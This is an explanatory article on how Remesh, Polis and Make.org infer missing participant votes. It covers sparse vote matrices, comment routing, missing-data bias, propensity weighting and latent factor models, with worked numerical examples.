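# Inferred votes in large-scale online deliberation: how Remesh and similar platforms fill in missing approvals, and what this does to the statements they select

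## How the platforms collect opinions and votes, and why most votes are missing

Online deliberation platforms let a large group answer a question in their own words and then vote on one another's answers. Governments, mediators and companies use them when a survey with fixed options is too narrow and the group is too big for a meeting. The best known include Remesh, a commercial American platform; Polis, free software maintained by the nonprofit Computational Democracy Project; and Make.org, a French civic technology company that runs large public consultations.

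Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, describes what these tools have in common. A group receives a prompt, everyone may respond, and everyone evaluates some of the responses. The system then uses the evaluations to select the few responses that best represent the group. The public therefore writes the options as well as choosing among them, whereas in an ordinary referendum officials write them. Ovadya's case for such systems starts from the fact that a town hall meeting would last for days if a thousand people spoke one after another.

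A thousand people can type a thousand answers in two minutes, which is more than anyone will read. Each participant therefore votes on only a fraction of the answers, and the platform still has to work out which ones represent the whole group. Some platforms use vote inference, in which a statistical model predicts how each person would have voted on the answers they never saw. The platform then picks representative answers using both the real and predicted votes.

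### One question on Remesh

In a Remesh session, which researchers call a collective dialogue, a moderator sends messages, polls and open prompts to a group, and the group responds. A session lasts 15 to 60 minutes and typically includes about ten open prompts. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) asked members of the US public to help write rules for AI assistants. In one prompt, they asked how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. The results screen lists 273 participants.

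Each participant types an answer of up to 500 characters. This answer is a statement that others can vote on (Remesh calls it a "response", Polis a "comment" and Make.org a "proposition"). In a live session, according to Remesh's *Question Type* help page, people may write during the first 80% of the time allotted to the question, after which the software submits whatever they have typed. In the vaccine session, one participant wanted "Only information provided by the AMA" (the American Medical Association), and another thought AI should stay off the subject and leave it to professionals.

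Participants then vote anonymously on other people's statements, which the software draws at random. In an agreement vote, a participant sees one statement and says whether they agree with it. In a pair-choice vote, they see two statements side by side and pick the one they prefer, or use a menu under the pair to say that they agree with both, disagree with both, find them similar, or are unsure. Someone who agrees with both statements may still much prefer one, which agreement votes would not show. Picking one statement from a pair shows that preference, but not whether the person finds either statement acceptable.

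Remesh expects each participant to complete 15 to 20 exercises, counting both kinds, during a two-minute live question. In the self-paced version, called Flex, the maximum is 10. Flex participants arrive one at a time and vote on what earlier arrivals wrote, so the first participant has nothing to vote on and nobody votes on the last one's statement.

When the question closes, the moderator sees a percentage beside each statement, which Remesh calls Percent Agree. Remesh's *Percent Agree* help page describes an estimate rather than a direct count of votes. Every participant has a score for every statement. An agreement vote sets the score above zero, a disagreement vote sets it below, and pair choices move it up or down. A model fills in the scores for statements the participant never saw. The software then divides the number of participants whose score is above zero by the number who answered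 the question, so people who never saw the statement count as much as those who voted on it.

The moderator can also split the percentages by demographic group. In the vaccine session, one statement was that the AI should give people all the available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency. It scored 55% overall, 46% among the 82 participants under 34, and 63% among the 84 participants aged 55 or over. The gap between the two age groups is 17 points, but the model must have inferred most of the votes behind the 46%. If each of the 273 participants wrote one statement, the average statement would have received only about six votes from participants under 34, even if all of them had cast 20 agreement votes and made no pair choices. The moderator cannot easily check how much of a percentage is inferred, since Remesh does not show how many votes each statement received.

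Beside the percentages, the moderator sees a list of frequent topics and Highlights, which Remesh describes as up to ten statements chosen so that each participant is likely to strongly agree with at least one. The number next to each Highlight is the count of participants who prefer it to the others, and this too draws on both kinds of vote. In a live session, the moderator uses these results to decide what to ask next. Participants see what share of the group agrees with their own statement, along with a representative sample of other people's statements, but Flex participants see neither. The predictions therefore help to decide what a live group discusses next, well before anyone writes a report.

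### Polis and Make.org

Polis has no countdown and no pair choices. A conversation can stay open for days or weeks, and participants agree, disagree or pass on one comment at a time. The Computational Democracy Project's *Votes* page lists the codes for these votes as 1, 0 and −1. On Make.org, too, people support or oppose short proposals from other participants. Unlike both, Remesh offers no neutral answer in agreement votes, which complicates comparison. To compare data from all three platforms in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) had to drop the neutral votes and pair choices and keep only agreement and disagreement.

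The platforms also treat missing votes differently. According to Lequeu and colleagues, Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement to prepare for sorting participants into opinion groups. Remesh tries to predict how each participant would have voted.

### Who uses them

Taiwan made Polis famous by using it to make policy, especially on regulating Uber. The surviving data from that consultation contain 49,996 votes by 1,921 people on 197 statements. Cities have also used Polis, including Bowling Green, Kentucky, whose conversation has been much studied.

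Remesh's best-known public client is the United Nations, which has run "digital dialogues" on the platform since 2020. Stephanie Williams held one for the UN in Libya during ceasefire negotiations, and the UN has held others in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Bolivia. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who used Remesh with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, report in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* that the total had passed 60 by early 2025. CMI (2026), a Finnish peace mediation organisation, reports that the UN's political and peacebuilding department has adapted Remesh in more than 20 contexts, including Afghanistan and Guatemala. The Collective Intelligence Project also uses the platform for its Global Dialogues on AI, which bring together 1,000 people from over 70 countries every two months, according to a case study by the recruitment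 firm Prolific.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues designed a policy consultation process and ran it three times. Each run took two weeks, cost on the order of $10,000 and had more than 1,500 participants, who together gave around 5,000 text answers and nearly 100,000 votes. By comparison, a citizens' assembly, in which a few dozen or a few hundred people meet to study an issue, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take months to arrange.

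Remesh mainly sells market research and employee research, not diplomacy. These make up nearly all the uses listed in Remesh's *Our Approach*, such as testing packaging, developing advertisements, and asking staff about their benefits. In late 2026 the company offers live sessions for up to 1,000 people, Flex sessions for up to 5,000, and small video interviews. It has also built an AI agent, Remy, which drafts discussion guides and answers questions about the results. Since July, customers have been able to access their studies from inside Claude or ChatGPT and have Remy build and run follow-up studies (Remesh, 2026). The answers come with citations to the underlying data. Still, an executive who asks a chatbot what the staff agree on may well receive a summary of estimated percentages, and the summary could easily omit that they are estimates.

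### The vote matrix

All of these systems store votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Each cell holds one participant's vote on one statement, and is empty if the participant was never asked. A matrix with many empty cells is called sparse. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* page states that many participants in a Polis conversation will not see many of the comments. Its picture of the Bowling Green data shows agreement in blue and disagreement in red. Yellow marks both passes and comments the participant did not see, even though only a pass is a decision not to take a side.

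Lequeu and colleagues list the size of 14 consultations, and dividing the votes by the number of cells gives the share that participants actually filled. Half of the 14 come out below 5%. Eight of them give a fair idea of the range:

| Consultation | Platform | Participants | Statements | Votes | Cells filled | Votes per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right-to-assemble | Remesh | 307 | 1,296 | 7,547 | 1.9% | 6 |
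| campus-protests | Remesh | 309 | 1,020 | 6,066 | 1.9% | 6 |
| march-on | Polis | 6,289 | 2,160 | 536,923 | 4.0% | 249 |
| bowling-green | Polis | 2,031 | 896 | 226,136 | 12.4% | 252 |
| vtaiwan.uberx | Polis | 1,921 | 197 | 49,996 | 13.2% | 254 |
| steuer-debate | Make.org | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 61.7% | 648 |
| gc-sante | Make.org | 25,058 | 1,331 | 226,010 | 0.7% | 170 |
| eurhope | Make.org | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 0.4% | 204 |

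(These counts appear to date from before Lequeu and colleagues discarded the neutral votes, so the usable share on Polis is probably somewhat lower.)

The German tax debate, steuer-debate, is the exception because it had only 25 statements, so a participant could vote on most of them in one sitting. Eurhope, a consultation in 22 languages on the future of Europe, is at the other extreme, with more than 99.6% of possible votes missing.

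How reliably a single statement can be judged depends on how many people voted on it, and the share of filled cells is a poor guide to that number. Eurhope looks worst by that measure, but the last column of the table shows that its average statement received about 204 votes, which is enough to estimate overall support quite well by simply counting. The average statement in Remesh's right-to-assemble dialogue received about six.

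The difference comes from how many participants write statements. Eurhope had one statement for about every 12 participants, so most people came to vote. On Remesh everyone answers the prompt, and in right-to-assemble there are about four statements per person, presumably because the data cover several prompts. Recruiting more people doesn't fix the shortage of votes when each new voter also adds a statement that needs votes. If each participant writes one statement and casts 12 agreement votes, the average statement gets 12 votes however many people take part, while the share of the matrix that participants fill falls from 4% with 300 people to 1.2% with 1,000 and about 0.2% with 5,000.

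### Why it is tempting to predict the rest

Twelve agreement votes each is a fairly generous assumption, given that Remesh's 10 or 15 to 20 exercises include the pair choices. How far do 12 votes go? When *n* randomly chosen people vote on a statement whose true agreement rate is *p*, the standard error of the observed rate, meaning its typical distance from the true one, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

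If half the group supports a statement, the standard error of an approval rate estimated from 12 votes is √(0.25 / 12), or about 14 percentage points. If six of the 12 voters agree, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate runs from roughly 25% to 75%, so a large majority of the group might oppose the statement or support it.

Approval estimates are even less certain when broken down by group. If the 300 participants fall into three groups of 100, each group casts about four votes on the average statement, and the standard error within a group rises to 25 percentage points. Yet people often use Remesh to get this breakdown. Konya, Schirch and colleagues chose their statements by looking for agreement that held across demographic divides, and four votes per group are too few to show whether it did.

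Some statements can also rank highly by luck, because the organisers are looking for the best of 300. If opinion on every statement were evenly split, the chance that at least 10 of 12 voters agreed with a given statement would be about 1.9%. An organiser who sorted the list by raw percentages would therefore find about six statements with 83% support or more, all by chance. Within a single group, where each statement has four voters, about 19 of the 300 would have unanimous support.

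More voting would solve this but take too long. To bring the standard error down to 5 points, a statement needs 100 votes, so each of the 300 participants would have to vote on 100 statements. At the pace Remesh quotes, that takes 10 minutes or more per prompt. A dialogue has about ten prompts, so voting alone would take about 100 minutes or more, and the whole dialogue is supposed to finish within an hour. Organisers could instead cut the number of statements, as in the German tax debate, but then someone has to decide which opinions the group votes on, and the attraction of these platforms was that participants could write the options themselves.

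Platforms can predict the missing votes without asking participants to vote on more statements. This is possible because people's opinions are correlated. For example, someone who has agreed with three statements in favour of stricter gun laws will probably agree with a fourth. The models that use these correlations draw on two sources of information.

One is the pattern of votes. A latent factor model gives every participant and every statement a short list of numbers and predicts agreement from how well the two lists match. Suppose a participant's numbers are 1.2 and −0.5, and a statement's are 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products gives 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76, which is above zero, so the model predicts that the participant agrees. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the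 sums fit the votes people cast. An analyst may later notice that the first number roughly tracks, say, trust in government, but the method does not depend on this.

The other source is the wording of the statements. A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a much longer list of numbers, so that texts it treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. "Pay for more doctors in villages" and "rural clinics need funding" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be close together. If only three people have voted on a statement, votes on similar statements can stand in for some of the missing ones. Remesh says its algorithm learns from both the voting exercises and the meaning of each answer.

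If the patterns are real, this can produce better estimates than counting 12 votes, and it produces them for every group at once. But Lequeu and colleagues tested several such models and found none that kept agreement rates statistically plausible across a whole consultation. In the example, 300 people cast 3,600 votes, and the completed matrix has 90,000 cells. The model extrapolates the other 86,400 entries from those votes, so they contain no new opinions. An agreement rate computed from them can be badly wrong while looking as precise as a count.

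## Which votes are collected, and what the missing ones may hide

Using a model to fill in missing votes assumes that the votes people cast are a fair guide to the ones they didn't. Whether this is true depends on who saw which statements. The software partly determines who sees what, and the rest depends on when people joined, how fast they voted and when they left.

### How the software picks the next statement

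Remesh chooses at random which votes to ask for, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Every possible vote has the same chance of coming up, with equal numbers of agreement votes and pair choices. This follows the principle of "fair hearing", that all statements get an equal opportunity to be read and judged. The platform All Our Ideas uses only pair choices and shows statements with few votes so far more often, which evens out the counts.

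Many other platforms show a long list of proposals, and the order matters a great deal. In *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, Janssens and Van De Putte (2026) argue that sorting by date rewards people who time their submissions well, and that sorting by popularity lets a large, like-minded group push everyone else's proposals down the page. They think random order may do better, although some proposals still get more attention by luck when there are too few users per proposal.

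Polis uses a weighted lottery, which it calls comment routing. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the weight of each statement as

Priority = [*P*(agree) × (1 − *P*(pass)) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]².

*N* is the number of votes on the statement so far, including passes. *P*(agree) is the number of agreements plus 1, divided by *N* + 2, and *P*(pass) is calculated the same way from passes, so both start at one half. Polis places participants on a map, with people who vote alike close together. *E*, the extremity, is how far from the centre a participant would land after agreeing with this statement and voting on nothing else, so it is high for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten. A statement's chance of appearing next is its priority divided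 by the total priority of all the statements still open to that participant.

Squaring magnifies the differences between statements. Suppose two statements have the same extremity and three votes each, all agreements on one and all passes on the other. The first two factors multiply to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the first and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the second, a ratio of 16, which becomes 256 after squaring. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, warns that a few early passes can keep participants from seeing a statement for a long time. Disagreement also lowers a statement's priority. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supports has 121 times the priority of one with the same extremity that everybody rejects.

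The rule has not always applied. Gelauff found that every statement had the same priority until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Anyone who reanalyses a conversation therefore needs to know when it took place.

### Latecomers, fast voters and people who leave

The Polis formula does not depend on who is voting, so two participants who arrive at the same moment have the same chance of being shown each statement. But people arrive at different times and stay for different lengths of time.

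Early statements collect more votes, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, and early participants miss later statements unless they return. Gelauff found that only about 8.5% do. The largest conversation in that study, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had more than 33,000 participants and received 26% of its votes in the first 24 hours. Statements written on the second day therefore missed about a quarter of the voting. Moderation can delay statements further, since about half of the conversations in the study hid each new statement until the organiser approved it.

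Order of arrival matters even more in Remesh's Flex sessions, where people vote only on earlier statements. Suppose 1,000 people take part and each casts ten agreement votes, spread evenly at random over the earlier statements. Statement number *i* then receives about 10 × ln(1000/*i*) votes on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The 20th statement gets about 39 votes, the 500th about seven and the 900th about one.

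The late voters may also be unrepresentative. In Flex, Remesh lets organisers set quotas and turns away participants whose quota is full. If young people fill theirs on the first day, the last hundred participants may nearly all be older, and nobody else can vote on the last hundred statements. Votes are also missing when an organiser reopens a finished live session as a Flex one. Remesh's *Convert a completed Live Conversation to a Flex* explains that the new session starts with the live statements and that the software then treats all the data as one conversation. The newcomers can vote on the live group's statements, but the live participants have left and can't vote on the new ones.

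People who vote more have more influence on almost every percentage. In their first session on Polis, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer, the median participant cast 28, and the top tenth cast 136 or more. One person who casts 136 votes contributes as many as about 23 people who cast six each. Those who stay longest also reach the low-priority statements, which people who leave early rarely see. Offering a small set of statements reduces the problem. When organisers did this, the median participant voted on 93% of the statements available, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations.

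In a live Remesh session, people vote until their two minutes run out, so fast readers cast more votes. Gelauff found that Polis participants spend about 10% longer on a statement when they disagree with the majority. If the same is true on Remesh, people with minority views cast slightly fewer votes.

Polis leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of its opinion groups, unless they have voted on everything available. Its map of these groups therefore omits people who quit after a few statements because the statements annoyed them. In the Taiwanese Uber consultation, this rule and the moderators' cuts reduced the number of participants on the map from nearly 2,000 to 1,238.

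Polis also adds votes that nobody cast, because it records every author as agreeing with their own statement. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their stance on their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5% of the cases with enough data. The method is rough, and some of those authors surely agreed with what they wrote. But when a statement has only four votes, the automatic one is a quarter of the total.

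### Three kinds of missing votes

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing.

Votes are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a vote is missing is unrelated to anyone's opinions or characteristics. A live Remesh session comes close to this if slow and fast voters hold similar views.

Votes are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance that a vote is missing depends only on data the platform has recorded. In the Flex example, older people were more likely to vote on late statements. The platform can correct for this age difference in voting if it knows everyone's age, and if people of the same age agree with a statement at the same rate whether or not they saw it.

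Votes are *missing not at random* if whether a vote is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Agora, a platform inspired by Polis, lets participants choose which statements to look at. If people mostly choose statements they like, the count for a statement will leave out opponents who skipped it because they disliked it.

Let *R* be whether a vote is present, *O* everything the platform has observed, and *M* the missing votes. The first case requires P(*R* | *O*, *M*) = P(*R*), and the second requires only P(*R* | *O*, *M*) = P(*R* | *O*). In the third case, the probability of *R* depends on *M* even when *O* is known.

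Polis conversations mix these cases. Polis uses recorded votes to choose which statements to show each participant, and this routing alone would leave votes missing at random. But a participant's decision to leave may depend on opinions they never recorded.

Filling each gap with the statement's average, as Polis does, treats the people who voted as a random sample of everyone. Latent factor models assume less, because they can use people's other votes to detect that a statement's voters came mostly from one camp, and predict something different for the other camp. Standard versions still assume that votes are missing at random, which means that among people with similar voting records, those who saw the statement and those who did not would agree with it at the same rate. This cannot be confirmed from the recorded votes. Small and colleagues concede that Polis's own adjustment for missing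 votes is "somewhat ad hoc" and that routing violates its assumptions.

### How a 70% majority can be an even split

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a town's consultation on transport, and one statement proposes running buses until midnight. Only 200 participants see it, and 140 of them (70%) agree. Of the 800 who never see it, 360 (45%) would have agreed. True support is therefore 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.

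With 200 votes, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 76%, well above the true figure, so the small sample does not explain the error. More votes from the same sort of people would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Testing the model on held-out votes would not help either. If an analyst hides 30 of the 200 votes, about 21 of them will be agreements. A model that gives everyone a 70% chance of agreeing will look well calibrated on those 30 votes. It will then estimate that 560 of the 800 people who never saw the statement support it, when the true number is 360.

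Lequeu and colleagues test their models on a random 15% of the votes cast, so their accuracy scores have this limitation. Their check on agreement rates has it too, because a model passes on a statement if the agreement rate after it fills in the missing votes falls inside the 95% interval calculated from the votes cast. In the bus example, a model that estimated 70% would pass, while one that estimated the true 50% would fail.

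### Weighting votes by the chance of seeing a statement

Suppose the organisers discover why the viewers were unusual. Half of the participants ride the bus regularly and half drive. The statement went up on an evening when mostly riders were online, so 150 of the 500 riders saw it but only 50 of the 500 drivers. Whether or not they saw it, 90% of riders and 10% of drivers support late buses. These figures produce the totals above.

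The organisers can correct the result by dividing each agreement by that person's chance of seeing the statement, a method called inverse propensity weighting. With *N* participants, the estimated agreement rate is

(1/*N*) × Σ *v*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the people who voted, *v*ᵢ is 1 for an agreement and 0 for a disagreement, and *π*ᵢ is the chance that person *i* saw the statement.

| Group | Participants | Saw it | Agreed | Chance of seeing it | Each agreement counts as | Estimated supporters |
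|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 500 | 150 | 135 | 30% | 3.33 people | 450 |
| Drivers | 500 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10 people | 50 |

The total is 500 supporters, or 50%, which is correct. But if nobody asked participants how they travel, and nothing else on record shows it, the organisers know only that 20% of the group saw the statement. They then count each agreement as five people, and the estimate goes back to 70%. So the same votes can be missing at random if the platform asked the right background question, and missing not at random if it did not.

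Recommender systems have long had this problem, because people mostly rate films they expected to like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied inverse propensity weighting to the training and testing of such systems, and many variants have followed. Doubly robust methods combine the weights with predictions of the model's errors, and remove the bias if either the weights or the predictions are right. *StableDR* (2022) reviews these methods and tries to make them more stable. The weights can make estimates unstable because someone with a 1% chance of seeing an item has to represent 100 people.

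A film site must also estimate the probabilities, since its users choose what to rate. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) reports that such estimates are often badly calibrated and that fixing them improves recommendations. Another remedy is to collect a few ratings of films that users did not choose themselves, and use them to correct a model trained on the rest. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) takes this approach and notes that such ratings are scarce because they are expensive.

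Weighting should be easier on deliberation platforms, because on most of them the software decides what people see and could log the probability of showing each statement. Yet the platforms do not appear to use weighting. Neither Small and colleagues' account of Polis nor Remesh's explanation of Percent Agree includes any weighting for exposure, and Lequeu and colleagues describe none in the models they compare. Gelauff recommends that platforms record what each participant saw and with what probability. Polis's exports omit this information.

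Even a perfect log would not help when a participant had no chance of seeing a statement. The first person in a Flex session could not have seen the 900th statement, so weighting later voters can make up for that missing vote only if we assume the later voters think like the first. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) proposes choosing who votes on which statements so as to guarantee fair representation, but this has the same problem with statements that arrive too late.

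### Passes

An empty cell usually means that the participant was never shown the statement, whereas a pass is a response to it. Polis's exports contain one row per vote, so someone who reads a statement and closes the page without voting leaves the same blank as someone who never saw it.

The median Polis participant passes on about 10% of the statements they answer, and a tenth of participants pass on nearly half or more. The button reads "Pass / Unsure", so a pass can mean confusion, indifference or ambivalence. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* page treats frequent passes as a possible sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but mentions a debate over whether expert opinions also attract passes because of their technical language. Gelauff's data offer some support for reading passes this way. Statements that moderators rejected had drawn a pass rate 6.7 percentage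 points higher than comparable statements, with no clear increase in disagreement.

Suppose 100 people see a statement, and 60 agree, 10 disagree and 30 pass. Support is 60% if the passes count and 86% if the analyst drops them. Dropping them also leaves 30 gaps that a model may fill. If the model follows the pattern of the other 70 votes, it will count about 26 of the people who passed as supporters. Lequeu and colleagues left out neutral votes, which was reasonable for comparing three platforms, but doing so in a real consultation could make a statement that many people found confusing look like common ground.

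Polis does distinguish passes from unseen statements when it draws its map. On its scale from −1 to 1, a person who passed stays at 0, while a person who never saw the statement gets the average, here (60 − 10)/100 = 0.5, and so counts as leaning towards agreement. Zero is still a crude way to record "I don't understand this", since it puts the person exactly halfway between agreement and disagreement.

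Remesh's agreement votes have no neutral answer, so a participant with no opinion has to choose a side to get to the next statement. The percentage the moderator sees counts that choice like any other.

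## Filling in votes from other votes: averages, low-rank completion and latent factors

The simplest way to fill a gap in the vote matrix is to average other participants' votes on the same statement. More complex methods also use the participant's own votes, so two people can get different predictions for the same statement. None of the methods below uses the wording of the statements.

### Average votes on Polis

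Polis uses this average because its next step, principal components analysis (PCA), needs a complete table. PCA treats each participant as a point with one coordinate per statement, and finds the two-dimensional map that moves the points as little as possible. Each axis of the map gives every statement a weight. To place a participant on an axis, the software subtracts each statement's average from the participant's vote on it, multiplies the difference by the statement's weight, and adds up the products.

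A gap that holds the average becomes zero after the subtraction, so it adds nothing to the sum. People who voted on few statements therefore end up near the centre of the map, whatever they think. Suppose a conversation has four statements, opinion is evenly split on each (so the averages are 0), and one axis gives all four a weight of 0.5. Three participants would agree with all four statements, but two of them leave early:

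| Votes cast | Row after filling the gaps | Position | Correction | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | × 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | × 1.41 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | × 2 | 1.0 |

On the uncorrected map, the person with one vote looks like a moderate. Polis moves such people outwards by multiplying each participant's position by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number the participant voted on. Multiplying by *C*/*C*ₚ would put all three people in the table at 2.0, but Small and colleagues found this correction too strong early in a conversation, probably because it assumes that a person's later votes will follow the first few. The square root is a compromise that leaves much of the distortion in place. In a conversation with 197 statements, like the one on Uber in Taiwan, a participant with seven votes would be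 about 4% as far from the centre as someone with the same views who voted on every statement, and 19% as far after the correction.

The correction can also overshoot, because Polis tends to show the statements that affect the map most first. If the weights were 0.9, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, someone who had voted on all four statements would be at 1.65, while someone who had voted only on the first would be at 0.9, or 1.8 after the correction. Small and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if the participant had voted on them. In heavily moderated conversations, the bug brought the correction factor close to 1, so the correction did almost nothing.

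Clumping at the centre is also why Polis has a seven-vote minimum. Small and colleagues call the number "somewhat arbitrary". The Computational Democracy Project, on its *Minimum Voting Threshold* page, calls it a "magic number" and says the minimum is sometimes stricter.

Polis then uses k-means clustering to divide the people on the map into two to five opinion groups, placing each person in the group whose centre is nearest. It tries each number of groups and keeps the one that separates people best, but a new number must come out best four times in a row before the display changes. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, raises doubts about each step. Filling gaps with averages may be crude, PCA is not a method for yes-or-no data, and k-means can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their own position.

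Polis uses the filled-in averages to sort participants into groups, but it calculates each group's agreement only from the votes its members cast. Calculating agreement from the completed table instead would make the groups look much more alike. In the late-bus example, 135 of the 150 riders who voted agreed (90%), as did 5 of the 50 drivers who voted (10%), for an overall rate of 70%. If each missing vote is filled in as 0.7, the riders' rate becomes (135 + 350 × 0.7)/500 = 76%, and the drivers' rate becomes (5 + 450 × 0.7)/500 = 64%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 80 points to 12, and a statement that divides them appears to have majority support in both.

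### One utility per statement

A statistical model can do the same job as the average while also estimating how uncertain the result is. The simplest one gives each statement *j* a single number *m*ⱼ, its utility, and assumes that everyone has the same chance of agreeing with it:

*P*(agree) = σ(*m*ⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A utility of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%.

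In *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (2023), Bilich, Masood and colleagues used this model as the baseline for an early Remesh system, and they call it "standard vote counting" on their poster. Their prior, an assumption about the agreement rate before any votes come in, counts as half an agreement and half a disagreement. If 9 of 12 voters agree, the estimate is 9.5/13 = 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

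Like the average, this model predicts the same thing for riders and drivers. The agreement rate also depends heavily on how the platform calculates it from the model's output. If 300 people take part, adding up their probabilities gives a rate of about 73%. But Remesh's Percent Agree counts the people whose utility is above zero. The 288 people who had not voted all have the same positive utility, so they would all count as supporters, and the rate would be 297 out of 300, or 99%. To avoid such results, a model has to make different predictions for different participants.

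### Latent factors

One method, collaborative filtering, fills in a person's missing votes by copying those of people with similar voting records. This works poorly when people have voted on few of the same statements. If 300 participants each vote on 12 randomly chosen statements out of 300, two of them will share about half a statement on average, and most pairs will have no votes to compare.

Latent factor models can connect people who have voted on none of the same statements, as long as other people's votes link those statements. In logistic matrix factorisation, participant *i* has a list of numbers *u*ᵢ, statement *j* has a list *t*ⱼ, and

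*P*(*i* agrees with *j*) = σ(*u*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ).

The dot stands for the sum of products described earlier. In that example the sum was 0.76, so the predicted chance of agreement is 68%. The software adjusts all the lists to maximize the probability of the votes people actually cast, usually with a penalty on large numbers so that a few votes do not produce extreme predictions.

Political scientists used related methods before these platforms existed. *Recovering a Basic Space From a Set of Issue Scales*, for example, estimates hidden dimensions directly from a table of answers with gaps. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, say that Polis, Remesh and Community Notes (X's fact-checking system) share the idea of inferring hidden features of people and opinions from ratings. Researchers also use factorisation to prepare test data. *Representation with Incomplete Votes*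 used it to fill the gaps in its Polis and Reddit datasets before testing methods for selecting statements, so those tests ran partly on inferred opinions.

The analyst must choose how many factors to use. With two factors, a model of 300 participants and 300 statements has 1,200 numbers to estimate from 3,600 votes. With ten factors it has 6,000, more than the number of votes, so it could fit noise in the data. With too few factors, it represents people with unusual combinations of views using patterns that don't describe them.

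### A completion by hand

In the table, four people vote on a town's transport policy, and a model with one factor predicts the missing votes, shown as percentages. The model gives each participant and each statement a number. To keep the arithmetic simple, participants' numbers are limited to between −2 and 2 and statements' numbers to between −1 and 1. Without limits or a penalty, the best fit would push some of these numbers towards infinity.

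| | More bike lanes | Car-free centre | Wider ring road | Cheaper parking | Participant's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | agree | disagree | 12% | 2 |
| Ben | disagree | 12% | agree | agree | −2 |
| Clara | 88% | agree | disagree | disagree | 2 |
| David | agree | 50% | agree | 50% | 0 |
| Statement's number | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | |

We can start by giving Ana a 2. She agreed with the bike lanes and the car-free centre, so those statements get positive numbers, and she rejected the ring road, so it gets a negative number. Ben voted the opposite way on the bike lanes and the ring road, so he gets −2. Clara voted the same way as Ana on both statements they both voted on, so she gets 2. Parking then gets −1, based on Ben's and Clara's votes. The signs are arbitrary, because flipping every sign in the table would produce the same predictions.

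The factor model predicts Ben's vote on the car-free centre by multiplying −2 by 1 and applying σ, which gives a 12% chance that he agrees. Only Ana and Clara voted on that statement and both agreed, so filling the missing votes with the average would give 100% support. The factor model instead estimates support at (1 + 1 + 0.12 + 0.50)/4, or about 65%, because Ben usually disagrees with Ana and Clara on other statements.

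The model fits David poorly. He likes bike lanes and also wants a wider ring road, perhaps because he favours spending on any kind of transport. If his number is *u*, the model gives his two votes a joint probability of σ(*u*) × σ(−*u*). This is 0.25 when *u* is 0 and about 0.10 when *u* is 2 or −2, so the best fit is 0, and every prediction for him is 50% even though he has clear opinions.

The model's predictions for David would have been worse if he had left after the first statement. With only his vote for bike lanes, the model would give him a 2, like Ana, and predict a 12% chance that he supports the ring road. A second factor for general enthusiasm about transport spending would fit both his votes, but two votes from one person are weak evidence that such a factor exists. The model could learn it more reliably from several people who vote like David, if they saw statements from both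 sides.

### Remesh's early model

Bilich and colleagues, who worked at Remesh and the United Nations, avoided choosing a number of factors in advance. Their model has a table *M* in which *m*ᵢⱼ is the utility of statement *j* to participant *i*, and it learns from both kinds of vote that Remesh collects. Let *A* be the set of agreements, *D* the disagreements, and *C* the pair choices in which participant *i* preferred statement *j* to statement *k*. The likelihood, meaning the probability of all the votes given the utilities, is

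∏_A σ(*m*ᵢⱼ + *b*ᵢ) × ∏_D [1 − σ(*m*ᵢⱼ + *b*ᵢ)] × ∏_C σ(*m*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢₖ),

where ∏ means multiplying over all the votes of that kind. The term *b*ᵢ allows for people who tend to agree with everything, although the version on the poster sets it to zero.

Suppose one statement has a utility of 1.5 to a participant, another has 0.5, and *b*ᵢ is zero. The model gives the participant an 82% chance of agreeing with the first statement, a 62% chance of agreeing with the second and, because the utilities differ by 1, a 73% chance of preferring the first. If the utilities were −0.5 and −1.5, the participant would probably disagree with both statements, but the chance of preferring the first would still be 73%. Agreement votes are therefore needed as well as preference votes to estimate whether the participant agrees with either statement.

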